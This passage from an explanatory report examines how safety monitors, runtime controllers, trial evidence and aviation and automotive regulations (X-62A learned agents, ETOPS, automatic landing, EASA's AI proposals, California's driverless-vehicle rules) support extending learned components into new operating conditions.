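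All three have to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. If one aircraft is at the minimum safe distance from another but closing fast, no command can prevent a breach. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the system therefore repeatedly simulates starting the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, immediately. The current state is safe if the aircraft would stay within every limit throughout the turn and finish in a condition it could maintain safely. As the smallest predicted margin shrinks, the system gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup.

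Singletary and colleagues tested the system in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and turned away from a virtual boundary. They report success on every test point, but the measured load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Restricting the command was enough to keep the load within limits in their model, but the real aircraft responded with a delay and overshot. A proof about a safety controller depends on how accurately the model represents the aircraft, so engineers need to set the limits with some margin.

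*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related method to a neural network flying a simulated X-62A. The method prevented violations after the researchers tuned the safety controller.

These systems enforce limits on altitude, position and load, which ordinary instruments measure. A runway detector could guide an aircraft toward a taxiway without breaking any of those limits, so the airline's monitor would have to compare the detector's box with an independent source, such as satellite position and a runway survey. A rain sensor could show that the aircraft had left the approved conditions. An out-of-distribution score could flag some unfamiliar images but would miss others, as it did with the dog images above.

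### Missed errors, false alarms and shared failures

Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error on one wet approach in 1,000. The monitor misses 5% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of the approaches without one. In 100,000 wet approaches, the detector makes 100 errors, and the monitor catches 95 and misses 5. The monitor also raises 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 20 of its alarms are real.

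Each alarm makes the crew abandon the approach and climb away, which carries some risk. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer errors but causes more of these manoeuvres. The table is based on the pessimistic assumption that one in 1,000 of them ends dangerously.

| Monitor setting | Missed errors | Alarms | Dangerous outcomes after alarms | Total dangerous outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 5%, false alarms 2% | 5 | 2,093 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
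| Misses 2%, false alarms 10% | 2 | 10,088 | 10.1 | 12.1 |

The more sensitive setting is worse overall, so the best setting depends on how safe the fallback is. Rain may also affect the fallback's safety, because an approach may be harder to abandon in a storm than in clear weather.

The monitor may also fail when the detector does. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors come from water on the lens, and the monitor uses the same camera. It might miss nine of those ten. If it misses 5% of the other 90, it misses 13.5 errors in total instead of 5, and even if it caught all 90, it would still miss nine.

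Rain can make such shared failures more common, so a missed-detection rate measured in dry weather does not apply in rain. Inserting artificial errors into dry images would also give a misleadingly good rate, because it leaves out the rain that affects both systems. Engineers need to test the monitor on errors the detector made in actual rain. A position source that doesn't depend on the camera would remove much of the problem, provided rain doesn't affect it too.

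### Confidence that depends on the weather

Some monitors estimate the component's uncertainty but ignore the conditions around it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines the two for an automated parking system that must not hit pedestrians. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect someone behind an obstacle, and traces its causes in a fault tree. It then attaches measurable conditions to each cause. For example, heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the worst of five fog levels means visibility below 60 metres.

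The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a table of probabilities for each one. The diagram also includes how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how adequate the tests were, and how uncertain the neural network is. To estimate that uncertainty, the system runs the neural network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. While the car drives, the system enters the current weather, road type and speed into the Bayesian network, which returns a confidence value.

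Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran their experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a car with a camera and a lidar sensor. A script changed the weather during the drive while the system calculated its confidence. The experiment shows that the calculation runs, but they don't compare the confidence values with actual detection errors or report how often the monitor misses an error or raises a false alarm. The probabilities initially come from expert judgment, so a precise-looking value may be no more reliable than that judgment.

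They also use simulation results to refine the ODD automatically, and their published rules show why someone needs to check the output. In the same conditions of light, fog and sun, one rule puts a car outside the ODD above about 44 km/h, and another puts it inside above about 57 km/h if the rain is below a threshold. A car at 60 km/h in light rain is therefore both inside and outside the ODD. In heavier rain at that speed, the rules permit driving when visibility is at most 2,615 metres and forbid it in clearer air, assuming fog is measured in the units given in their list of limits. Linking uncertainty to causes of hazards still seems sensible, because engineers can inspect and argue about each link, but this study doesn't establish that it makes a car safer.

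### Learned agents in the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to behave like other aircraft. It had already carried learned controllers for almost two years. Hobbs and colleagues describe three layers of protection. The experimental system operates in a smaller envelope than the F-16's own, which leaves room to recover. Automatic safety trips switch it off and restore normal F-16 handling if it crosses certain limits. A safety pilot on board can take control at any time.

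The agents started in simulation, where one beat an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020. According to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, the programme had planned to test agents in smaller aircraft next. Instead it went directly to the X-62A, saving a year or more. DARPA credited the X-62A testbed with making this possible. The programme therefore relied on strong protection around the software instead of one of its planned small steps.

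The 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* records 12 flights in the first campaign, between 1 and 16 December 2022. Agents from two programmes flew against virtual opponents. FlightGlobal reported more than 17 hours of flight under AI control, citing Lockheed Martin, which had helped upgrade the aircraft. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In an example from *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, pilots found that the company's agent approached a target too aggressively before firing, so engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training.

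The test wing said the safety trips let one team update its agents and fly them again within hours. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that such protection is needed because learned software can respond differently to the same request.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. DARPA claims that the X-62A never violated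 human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024).

Those 21 flights provide little evidence of how reliable any one agent was. Even if a single unchanged version had flown all of them without failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 13% per flight. The flights are better evidence for the safeguards, which allowed immature software to fly without harming anyone. But the organisations running the programme supplied these accounts, and "never had to disengage" doesn't cover interventions by the automatic trips.

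The programme has kept adding new conditions. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that an AI-controlled flight carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in May 2024. In the Have Remy project, the best of dozens of missile-evading agents moved through increasingly realistic simulations to about six real flights in autumn 2025. Aerospace America reports that, to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The crew took the controls whenever an agent finished its task or exceeded the safety parameters.

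In April 2026, agents began intercepting a real aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force also tested new rules to keep an agent within user-chosen limits. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38 jet. The next upgrade is due to add a radar. Using live sensor data is a substantial extension because the agents now have to cope with sensor errors as well as another aircraft's movements.

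### A distillation column in Japan

The Japanese company Yokogawa introduced a learned controller in a setting that runs continuously and changes more slowly. In March 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that the controller had run a distillation column for 35 consecutive days in January and February. It had been trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage them well.

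The controller had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies developed it in simulation and checked its behaviour before connecting it to the plant's existing control system. They reported that the product met its standards despite rain, snow and sudden temperature changes.

If the 840 hours in 35 days were independent, a failure-free run would limit the failure rate to about one in 280 hours with 95% confidence. The hours weren't independent, and all fell in winter, so the trial could not show how the controller would behave in summer. The plant kept using the controller for about a year before ENEOS Materials, which had taken over that part of JSR's business, formally adopted it in March 2023. By then it had worked across an outdoor temperature range of about 40°C. The companies also reported that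 the same controller remained usable after a maintenance shutdown had changed the plant, and that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control.

The year of operation fills the most obvious gap in the 35-day trial. But the published results mainly cover quality, energy and workload, and don't give a rate of dangerous errors or operator interventions. In 2025, Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco announced that several controllers of the same type were operating at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. That plant has a different process, so the Japanese record can support the general method but can't show how well those controllers perform.

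### What a human supervisor can catch

The operators of a distillation column often have minutes to notice a drift and correct it. In the X-62A's closest engagements, the aircraft were 2,000 feet apart. If they were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot can hardly notice an unexpected turn, decide that it is wrong and take over in that time. At that distance, safety has to come from the separation rules and automatic trips.

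Drivers usually need several seconds to take back control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A car at that speed travels more than 140 metres in 4.6 seconds. People respond faster in emergencies, but the average response time is a poor basis for a safety margin because some people take several times as long.

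These drivers also received a request to take over. Noticing an error without an alert is harder, and people are worse at noticing rare events. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Although targets became 50 times rarer, the share of all images with a missed target fell only about twelvefold, from 3.5% to 0.3%. A supervisor of a good component may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than a supervisor of a poor one. The earlier assumption that a pilot notices 99 of every 100 wrong boxes would need to be tested with errors as rare as those in service.

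Supervisors can fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable car on a test track. When the car failed to avoid an obstacle, 21 of them hit it, even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it. Supervision is still worth having, since most drivers did avoid the obstacle, but an eye-tracking camera cannot confirm that someone is ready to intervene.

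A safe supervised trial also leaves out much of what unsupervised operation would involve. When a pilot takes over, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as they do for a car that braked. If the pilot never takes over, the detector may have made no serious errors, or the pilot may have missed them and been lucky. In Have Remy, the crew also took off, chose when to start each agent and flew the aircraft afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues proposed a test in daylight and good visibility, with a safety pilot who would take over if other traffic came close. A system without a crew would need evidence for each of those tasks and conditions.

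Before removing the pilot's check, the airline can have the pilot and the monitor look for errors separately. Suppose the pilot catches 50 errors and the monitor catches 90, including 45 that the pilot also caught. The five that only the pilot caught would have gone uncorrected without a pilot. If the two fail independently, the total number of errors is about 50 × 90 ÷ 45, or 100, so both missed about five more. If a reflection on wet tarmac can make both miss an error, they probably missed more than five.

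## How has aviation extended the use of automation?

If the airline's trial in light rain goes well, a regulator has to decide what further conditions the detector may operate in and how much flying to require before each extension. Aviation authorities have published numerical requirements for this kind of decision in two earlier cases, twin-engine flight over oceans and automatic landing in fog. The twin-engine case is the clearest example of regulators extending operating limits as a measured failure rate fell, though it has little to do with automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for learned components only in November 2025.

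### Twin-engine flight over oceans

From 1953, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could hold on one engine. Piston engines failed too often to allow a longer limit. Jet engines were far more reliable, and in 1985 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began letting airlines fly twin-engine jets up to 120 minutes from an airport, under a scheme called ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations). The FAA added a 180-minute limit in 1988, in its Advisory Circular 120-42A, and a 2007 rule allowed longer distances. In 2011 the FAA approved some Boeing 777s for 330 minutes.

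Each step depends on the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. Under the 2007 rule, the manufacturer calculates this rate as a 12-month average across the world fleet of aircraft with the same airframe and engine. A shutdown counts whatever its cause, even if the engine restarts and runs normally. Before a type's first approval, the world fleet normally has to accumulate 250,000 engine hours. Each airline also needs its own experience.

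| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Airline's earlier experience | Double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | A year with the aircraft type | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | A year of 120-minute operations | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | Two years at 180 minutes or more, including one at 240 | 1.1 |

The last column is a simple calculation, not part of the rules. If r is the chance that one engine stops in an hour and t is the diversion time in hours, the chance per flight hour that one engine stops and the other then stops during the diversion is

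2 × r × r × t

For 120 minutes, this is 2 × 0.00005 × 0.00005 × 2, or ten in a billion. The 330-minute diversion is 2.75 times as long, but the permitted shutdown rate is one-fifth as high and appears twice in the formula, so the result is about one-ninth as large. The calculation assumes that the aircraft is always at its greatest permitted distance from an airport and that the extra load on the second engine does not make it more likely to fail.

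A rate of one double failure in a billion hours is too low to measure directly, so regulators measure single shutdowns, which are frequent enough to count and usually harmless. At the rate allowed for 180 minutes, 250,000 engine hours would produce five shutdowns on average. At 95% confidence, five shutdowns are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.042 per 1,000 engine hours, about twice the limit, so an early approval rests on an imprecise estimate. At the same allowed rate, a fleet with five million engine hours would have about 100 shutdowns, enough to estimate the rate fairly well.

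The formula also assumes that the two engines fail independently. ETOPS maintenance rules protect that assumption by limiting when the same mechanic can do the same work on both engines during one visit, but they can't remove every shared cause of failure. In January 2008, a British Airways 777 arriving from Beijing lost thrust in both engines within seconds of each other and landed short of the runway at Heathrow. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded that ice had built up in the fuel system, broken loose and restricted the flow to both engines. Certification tests had not covered this risk because nobody had recognised it, and no record of single-engine shutdowns could have predicted the double failure.

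### The Boeing 777's early approval

Under the 1988 scheme, a new airliner had to spend its first years close to land while it built up a service record. Boeing wanted airlines to fly the 777 across oceans from the start, so it asked the FAA to accept design and test evidence instead of service experience. The FAA agreed to special conditions that required Boeing to show how the design dealt with the causes of shutdowns on earlier aircraft, run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and a complete aircraft through 1,000, and resolve the problems it found. The FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, and United Airlines began passenger service on 7 June.

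European regulators, then working together as the Joint Aviation Authorities, did not accept the substitution. They limited the 777 to 120 minutes when it entered service and required European airlines to complete a year of trouble-free flying at that limit before moving to 180.

Counting alone favours the European position. The two tests amount to 5,000 engine flights, because the aircraft had two engines. Even if each flight had lasted three hours and no engine had stopped, the resulting 15,000 engine hours would support an upper limit on the shutdown rate of only 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the rate that 180 minutes requires. Demonstrating the required rate by counting would take about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown.

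The case for the FAA's decision rested instead on the known causes of engine shutdowns. Engineers can usually trace a shutdown to something specific, such as a cracked pipe or a faulty sensor, and check whether a new design has removed it. Decades of jet service had given them a long list of such causes. But a new design can also fail in a new way. In 1997 British Airways temporarily took its 777s off transatlantic routes because of worn gearbox bearings in their engines, which were a different make from United's.

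No 777 has crashed from independent failures of both engines, but such failures should be so rare that the absence of a crash doesn't settle the dispute. The FAA's 2007 rule kept both routes to approval. A manufacturer that takes the test-based route has to report and resolve problems as the fleet builds up its service record.

The 777's route to approval would appeal to the airline because it would avoid a long wait for wet approaches. But the detector's developers have no comparable list of causes, and retraining the detector on images it got wrong doesn't prove that they have removed whatever caused the errors.

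### Automatic landing in fog

An automatic landing system steers the aircraft along radio beams from the ground and uses a radio altimeter to measure its height just before touchdown. British European Airways made the first automatic landing on a commercial passenger flight in June 1965, with a Trident. Airlines did not rely on such systems in fog until years later.

Regulators set minima for each airline's approaches. These include the decision height, at which the crew must see the runway or climb away, and the runway visual range, how far a pilot can see along the runway. Category I approaches have a decision height of at least 200 feet and a visual range of at least 550 metres. Category II goes down to 100 feet and about 300 metres. Category III goes lower, and some Category III landings have no decision height.

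Under guidance that EASA published in 2012 with its air operations rules, an airline that wanted to use lower minima first had to make at least 30 approaches and landings with the system on each aircraft type, or at least 100 if it wanted a decision height below 50 feet. It could make them on ordinary flights in good weather. If more than 5% were unsuccessful, for example because the system disconnected, the airline had to make more, at least ten at a time, until the overall rate fell to 5%. No more than 30% of the flights could use the same runway, which partly guards against the clustering that made 2,995 wet approaches in 30 storms such weak evidence. A newcomer also needed six months of Category I operation with the aircraft type before starting Category II, and usually six months in Category II or the easier part of Category III before attempting the harder part. After approval, the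 airline had to keep recording its approaches and report the unsatisfactory ones.

These landings can't show that the system is safe enough, because five unsuccessful landings in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The FAA's 1999 criteria for Category III allow at most a one-in-a-million chance that the outer wheels touch down more than 70 feet from the centre line, on a runway whose edge is usually 75 feet from it. For each aircraft type, the manufacturer provides evidence once that the system meets this limit, using simulations of wind and beam errors that it checks against test flights. The airline's landings test what may differ between airlines, such as maintenance, crew procedures and runways.

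Automatic landings in good weather can count toward permission to land in fog, because fog blocks the pilots' view but hardly affects the radio beams that guide the automatic system. Clear weather can be harder for the system, because controllers allow aircraft closer to the transmitters, where they can disturb the beams. In November 2011, a Singapore Airlines 777 landing automatically at Munich ran off the runway after a departing aircraft disturbed the beam. Controllers were not keeping the area clear for an automatic landing because visibility was good.

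The runway detector has the opposite problem, because rain directly changes the image it receives.

### What the detector lacks

Both schemes worked because regulators could measure a failure rate, collect many comparable events and require airlines to report them. ETOPS relied on all three more heavily than the other scheme did.

The crew notices an engine shutdown and the aircraft records it, but a box drawn in the wrong place may go unnoticed, particularly if the pilot lands by eye and never looks at it. The airline could create a similar measure by counting how often the box is more than a set distance from the surveyed runway. The regulator could track this count, but it would be harder to convert into an accident rate than a count of shutdowns. The regulator can estimate the chance of losing both engines by multiplying two small probabilities, but this may not work for the detector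 and its monitor because water on the lens could affect both.

Comparable events are harder to obtain for a learned component. An hour of cruise over Canada puts much the same stress on an engine as an hour over the Atlantic, so ETOPS mostly extended exposure to a familiar hazard, and engineers could calculate the risk that each extra minute added. Moving from dry daylight to rain at dusk changes the detector's task, and conditions can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. The engine also stays largely the same while its service record grows, whereas developers may retrain the detector.

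Reporting is the easiest of these conditions for a regulator to create. The regulator can require airlines to log every disagreement, the weather and the software version, and to share the results. Much of the strength of ETOPS came from combining shutdown records from all the airlines that used the same engine. Airlines with the same detector could combine their records too, provided they all used the same distance to define an error. Without shared records, a small airline would need many years to collect enough wet approaches of its own.

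### EASA's proposal

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 would introduce general standards for trustworthy AI across aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The rules would depend partly on how much authority a system has, which EASA (2026) divides into four levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. The runway detector examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI-based system | Runway detector |
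|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with users or a link to decisions | Sorts stored images after a flight |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Draws a box on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight | Guides the autopilot while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Guides a landing with no pilot ready to take over |

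The airline can therefore change the detector's level by connecting it to the autopilot, even if the detector and the weather stay the same. That seems right, since removing the pilot's check can raise the rate of uncorrected errors a hundredfold. EASA also wants assurance to match both the risk and people's reliance on the system, and warns that having a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself.

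According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, which quotes EASA at length, the proposal would require organisations to define the operational domain of each system. They would have to ensure that training, validation and test data represent that domain, keep the data sets independent, and be able to trace their origin. Once the system is in use, they would track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records for investigators. EASA would initially limit how critical an AI function could be.

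This covers much of what made ETOPS work, including measurement and records, but it doesn't yet have an equivalent of the ETOPS threshold of 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours. EASA suggests that regulators ask what validation evidence exists, whether it covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect a change in the data, but it gives no thresholds. A single threshold for all of aviation would make little sense, because suggesting the wrong radio frequency matters less than suggesting the wrong runway. The airline and its regulator would still have to agree on a threshold for wet approaches.

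The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and cautioned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings at its present maturity. That position would rule out most of Level 2, whatever the failure rate. The association also considers systems unsuitable for such uses if people can't follow their decision-making. A long record of correct landings would not answer that objection, and it is difficult to answer in any other way for a neural network that reads images. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA does not expect to see approvals at Level 2 or the lower part of Level 3 before 2035.

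The general standards also need to be connected to the rules airlines and manufacturers already follow. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, leaves that work to later stages and lists the regulations on airworthiness and air operations among those to amend. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that EASA had promised a second proposal for this purpose in 2026.

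EASA's second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to each part of aviation, but nothing else is known about its contents. Comments on the first proposal closed on 10 March 2026, and neither of the two new proposals on EASA's consultation list in late July concerned AI. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

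According to its March 2024 concept paper on Level 1 and Level 2 systems, EASA may apply the paper's guidance to individual certification projects, so manufacturers can already begin. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, expected that a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

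### From the planned operation to the ODD

EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and ODD for those of the learned component inside it. The two may differ. For example, an aircraft's operational domain might include rainfall up to 4 millimetres an hour, but the detector's input is an image.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a paper from DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre, addresses how to get from one description to the other. It points out that EASA's guidance relies on both descriptions and a concept of operations, which sets out how people will use the system, but doesn't explain how developers should write them. The paper proposes a method for defining all three.

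The airline would start by stating how it plans to use the detector, for example as a cross-check on approaches at dusk and in rain, at certain airports, with a pilot flying. From this, engineers would set the operational domain, which covers the rainfall, light, airports, distances and runway lighting that the system must handle. They would then work out how each of these affects the image. Rain might add drops on the lens, reflections on the tarmac and lower contrast, so one condition in the operational domain becomes three in the ODD. If a jet of air keeps the lens clear, the drops may be left out, but the airline would then need evidence that the jet works.

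Defining the ODD from the planned use reveals gaps that can be missed when the boundary is drawn from recorded flights. If crews will land in rain at dusk and the airline has no such images, the ODD contains a condition without data, and the airline must collect some or give up that part of the operation. A boundary based on past flights would exclude that condition. Neither approach resolves Ryan and McDermid's objection that a network may respond to patterns nobody thought to list.

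### EASA and Daedalean's study of landing guidance

Between July 2019 and March 2020, EASA studied a system much like the airline's, a neural network for visual landing guidance. It worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such systems. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) summarises that study and then describes a second one, on detecting other aircraft.

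The main result was a W-shaped development process. Conventional aviation development follows a V, down from requirements to detailed design and back up through tests. The W adds a second dip for learning. Developers first set requirements, then collect and label data, choose how to train and measure the model, train it, and evaluate it on separate test data. Next they transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the transfer can change its outputs. They also check independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used the data correctly. Finally, they test the complete system against its requirements.

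Verifying the model twice matters because flight computers often can't run the version that developers trained. For example, engineers may store its numbers with fewer digits to make it faster. A box that was barely correct on the development computer might then be wrong in the aircraft, so engineers can't assume the earlier test score still applies.

Cima and colleagues also warn against loosely testing many models on the same final data. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each should make about ten errors. If their errors are independent, there is about a 75% chance that the best detector makes five or fewer, in which case the team would report an error rate no more than half the true one. Similar models tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is usually smaller, but the team should still test its final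 choice on images that played no part in choosing it.

For the airline, the W is a useful list of work to repeat when rain is added to the requirements, because every later step depends on them. The study is less helpful on how much evidence is enough. Cima and colleagues hold that any guarantee about unseen data requires the new inputs to match the conditions identified in development, and the first wet approaches lack that match. Half the work came from a company that wanted to sell such systems, and the report states that it creates no expectation of future approval.

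### A draft industry standard

The airline's suppliers would normally show compliance through industry standards. Existing standards rely on engineers being able to trace each piece of software back to a requirement, which isn't possible for a trained network. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard to cover such networks, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

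SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and only models that stay fixed in service. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level from A, where an error could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft covers nothing more critical than level C, or an equivalent level for air traffic systems.

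If the detector guided the autopilot in poor visibility, a wrong box could cause a crash, so the whole function would need level A. Existing aviation practice lets engineers divide a function between independent parts, with one at level A and another as low as C. The airline could still use a level C detector if a conventional monitor at level A could prevent the crash without relying on the detector. A monitor that used the same wet camera would probably fail that condition. The ceiling in effect requires the kind of protection that the X-62A's test team built around its learned agents.

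The committee considers a deployed model to be software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same presentation also ties safety to performance thresholds and accepted errors, so a detector that makes some errors can presumably still count as correct if its errors stay below the stated rate in the stated conditions. The same unchanged detector could then be correct for dry daylight and incorrect for rain.

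The first ballot on the standard, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June, but warned that the schedule might change. Reinforcement learning, which Yokogawa used for its distillation controller, would be left to a later issue. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the due date for a draft analysis of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, along with supporting information for the standard.

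### Systems that keep learning in service

The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. It is a plan for developing methods of approval and does not set criteria that an applicant can meet. The FAA intends to work within existing aviation safety requirements, begin with lower-risk uses and draw on industry standards. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, because they raise different assurance problems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report covering work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

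EASA is stricter about learning in service, and told Halldale that certified systems may not learn during operation at this stage. Developers would train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a broader concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. That doesn't necessarily mean EASA would allow learning in service, because a system trained by reinforcement learning, like Yokogawa's controller, doesn't have to keep learning once it is deployed.

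The restriction lets a fleet pool its operating experience, so evidence accumulates faster. Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft, each making five landings a day, and one landing in ten is wet. The fleet makes 50 wet approaches a day, so if every aircraft uses the same fixed detector, it can complete the 2,995 error-free approaches from the earlier example in about 60 days. If each aircraft adjusted its own detector, the fleet would soon be using 100 different versions. An aircraft that then stopped adjusting its detector would need more than 16 years to complete the same number of approaches alone.

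One drawback of a fixed detector is that, if an airport's new runway lights cause an error, the detector will repeat it on every approach until someone notices and installs an update. Under EASA's approach, the airline could collect images from those approaches, retrain the detector on the ground and test the new version before sending it to the fleet.

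## What must a driverless-car operator show before widening its service?

A company that wants to widen its driverless taxi service in California must complete a fixed number of test miles and update its safety case, but the state sets no failure rate that the company must meet over those miles. By contrast, an airline that wants to fly a twin-engine jet farther from land needs a low enough rate of engine shutdowns.

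### Three stages and their miles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. A company must test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can apply for deployment, which includes carrying the public or freight for a fee (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also allow driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more on the roads, which the state used to prohibit.

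The mileage requirements below come from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They apply to vehicles that will eventually run without a driver.

| Permission sought | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | 50,000 miles without a driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver and 500,000 without |
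| Wider driverless testing | 25,000 miles with a safety driver | 250,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Wider deployment | 25,000 miles with or without a safety driver | 250,000 miles, including 50,000 without a driver in California |

Only miles in autonomous mode on public roads count, and the company must spread them throughout the ODD. For vehicles that can't exceed 25 mph, 10,000 miles replaces each light-vehicle figure. Before taking any vehicle onto public roads, the company must also test it under controlled conditions that simulate each ODD as closely as practicable.

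The requirement for wider deployment is looser than the usual sequence. As worded, a robotaxi company that wants to add freeways could complete all 25,000 miles with safety drivers, then carry passengers there without them. That record would cover the car and the driver together, as with the pilot who catches the runway detector's errors. The DMV can ask for more information before it approves the change, but the mileage rule itself doesn't require evidence of how the car performs without a safety driver.

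### The safety case and the decision

Each application for a new or wider permit must describe the safety case. The description covers functional safety (hazards from faults), the safety of the intended function (hazards from a system that has no faults but still performs inadequately), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. It also includes the operational design domain (ODD), the expected fleet size and how the company tests for known and unknown unsafe scenarios.

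According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV made AI safety a separate subject because machine learning brings risks of its own. No single standard covers automated driving, so the DMV doesn't impose one for the whole safety case but requires each company to state which standards and methods it used. The DMV also accepts an account of how the evidence supports the argument, without requiring all the evidence, which can be highly technical and very long.

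That choice saves work but limits what a reviewer can find. A reviewer might learn from the description that the company has no argument about rain, but might not learn that every rainy mile came from the same three storms. The DMV can consult outside experts and request more information, so what its reviewers find depends heavily on how often it does so.

Even after completing the miles, a company can get a permit only if the DMV is satisfied that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV has not set a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk.

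Robotaxi companies in California have two regulators. The DMV decides whether their vehicles may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates companies that carry paying passengers. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the DMV's new rules leave the Commission's requirements unchanged. DMV approval for a new area therefore doesn't by itself allow a company to sell rides there.

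### Seven changes that require an amended permit

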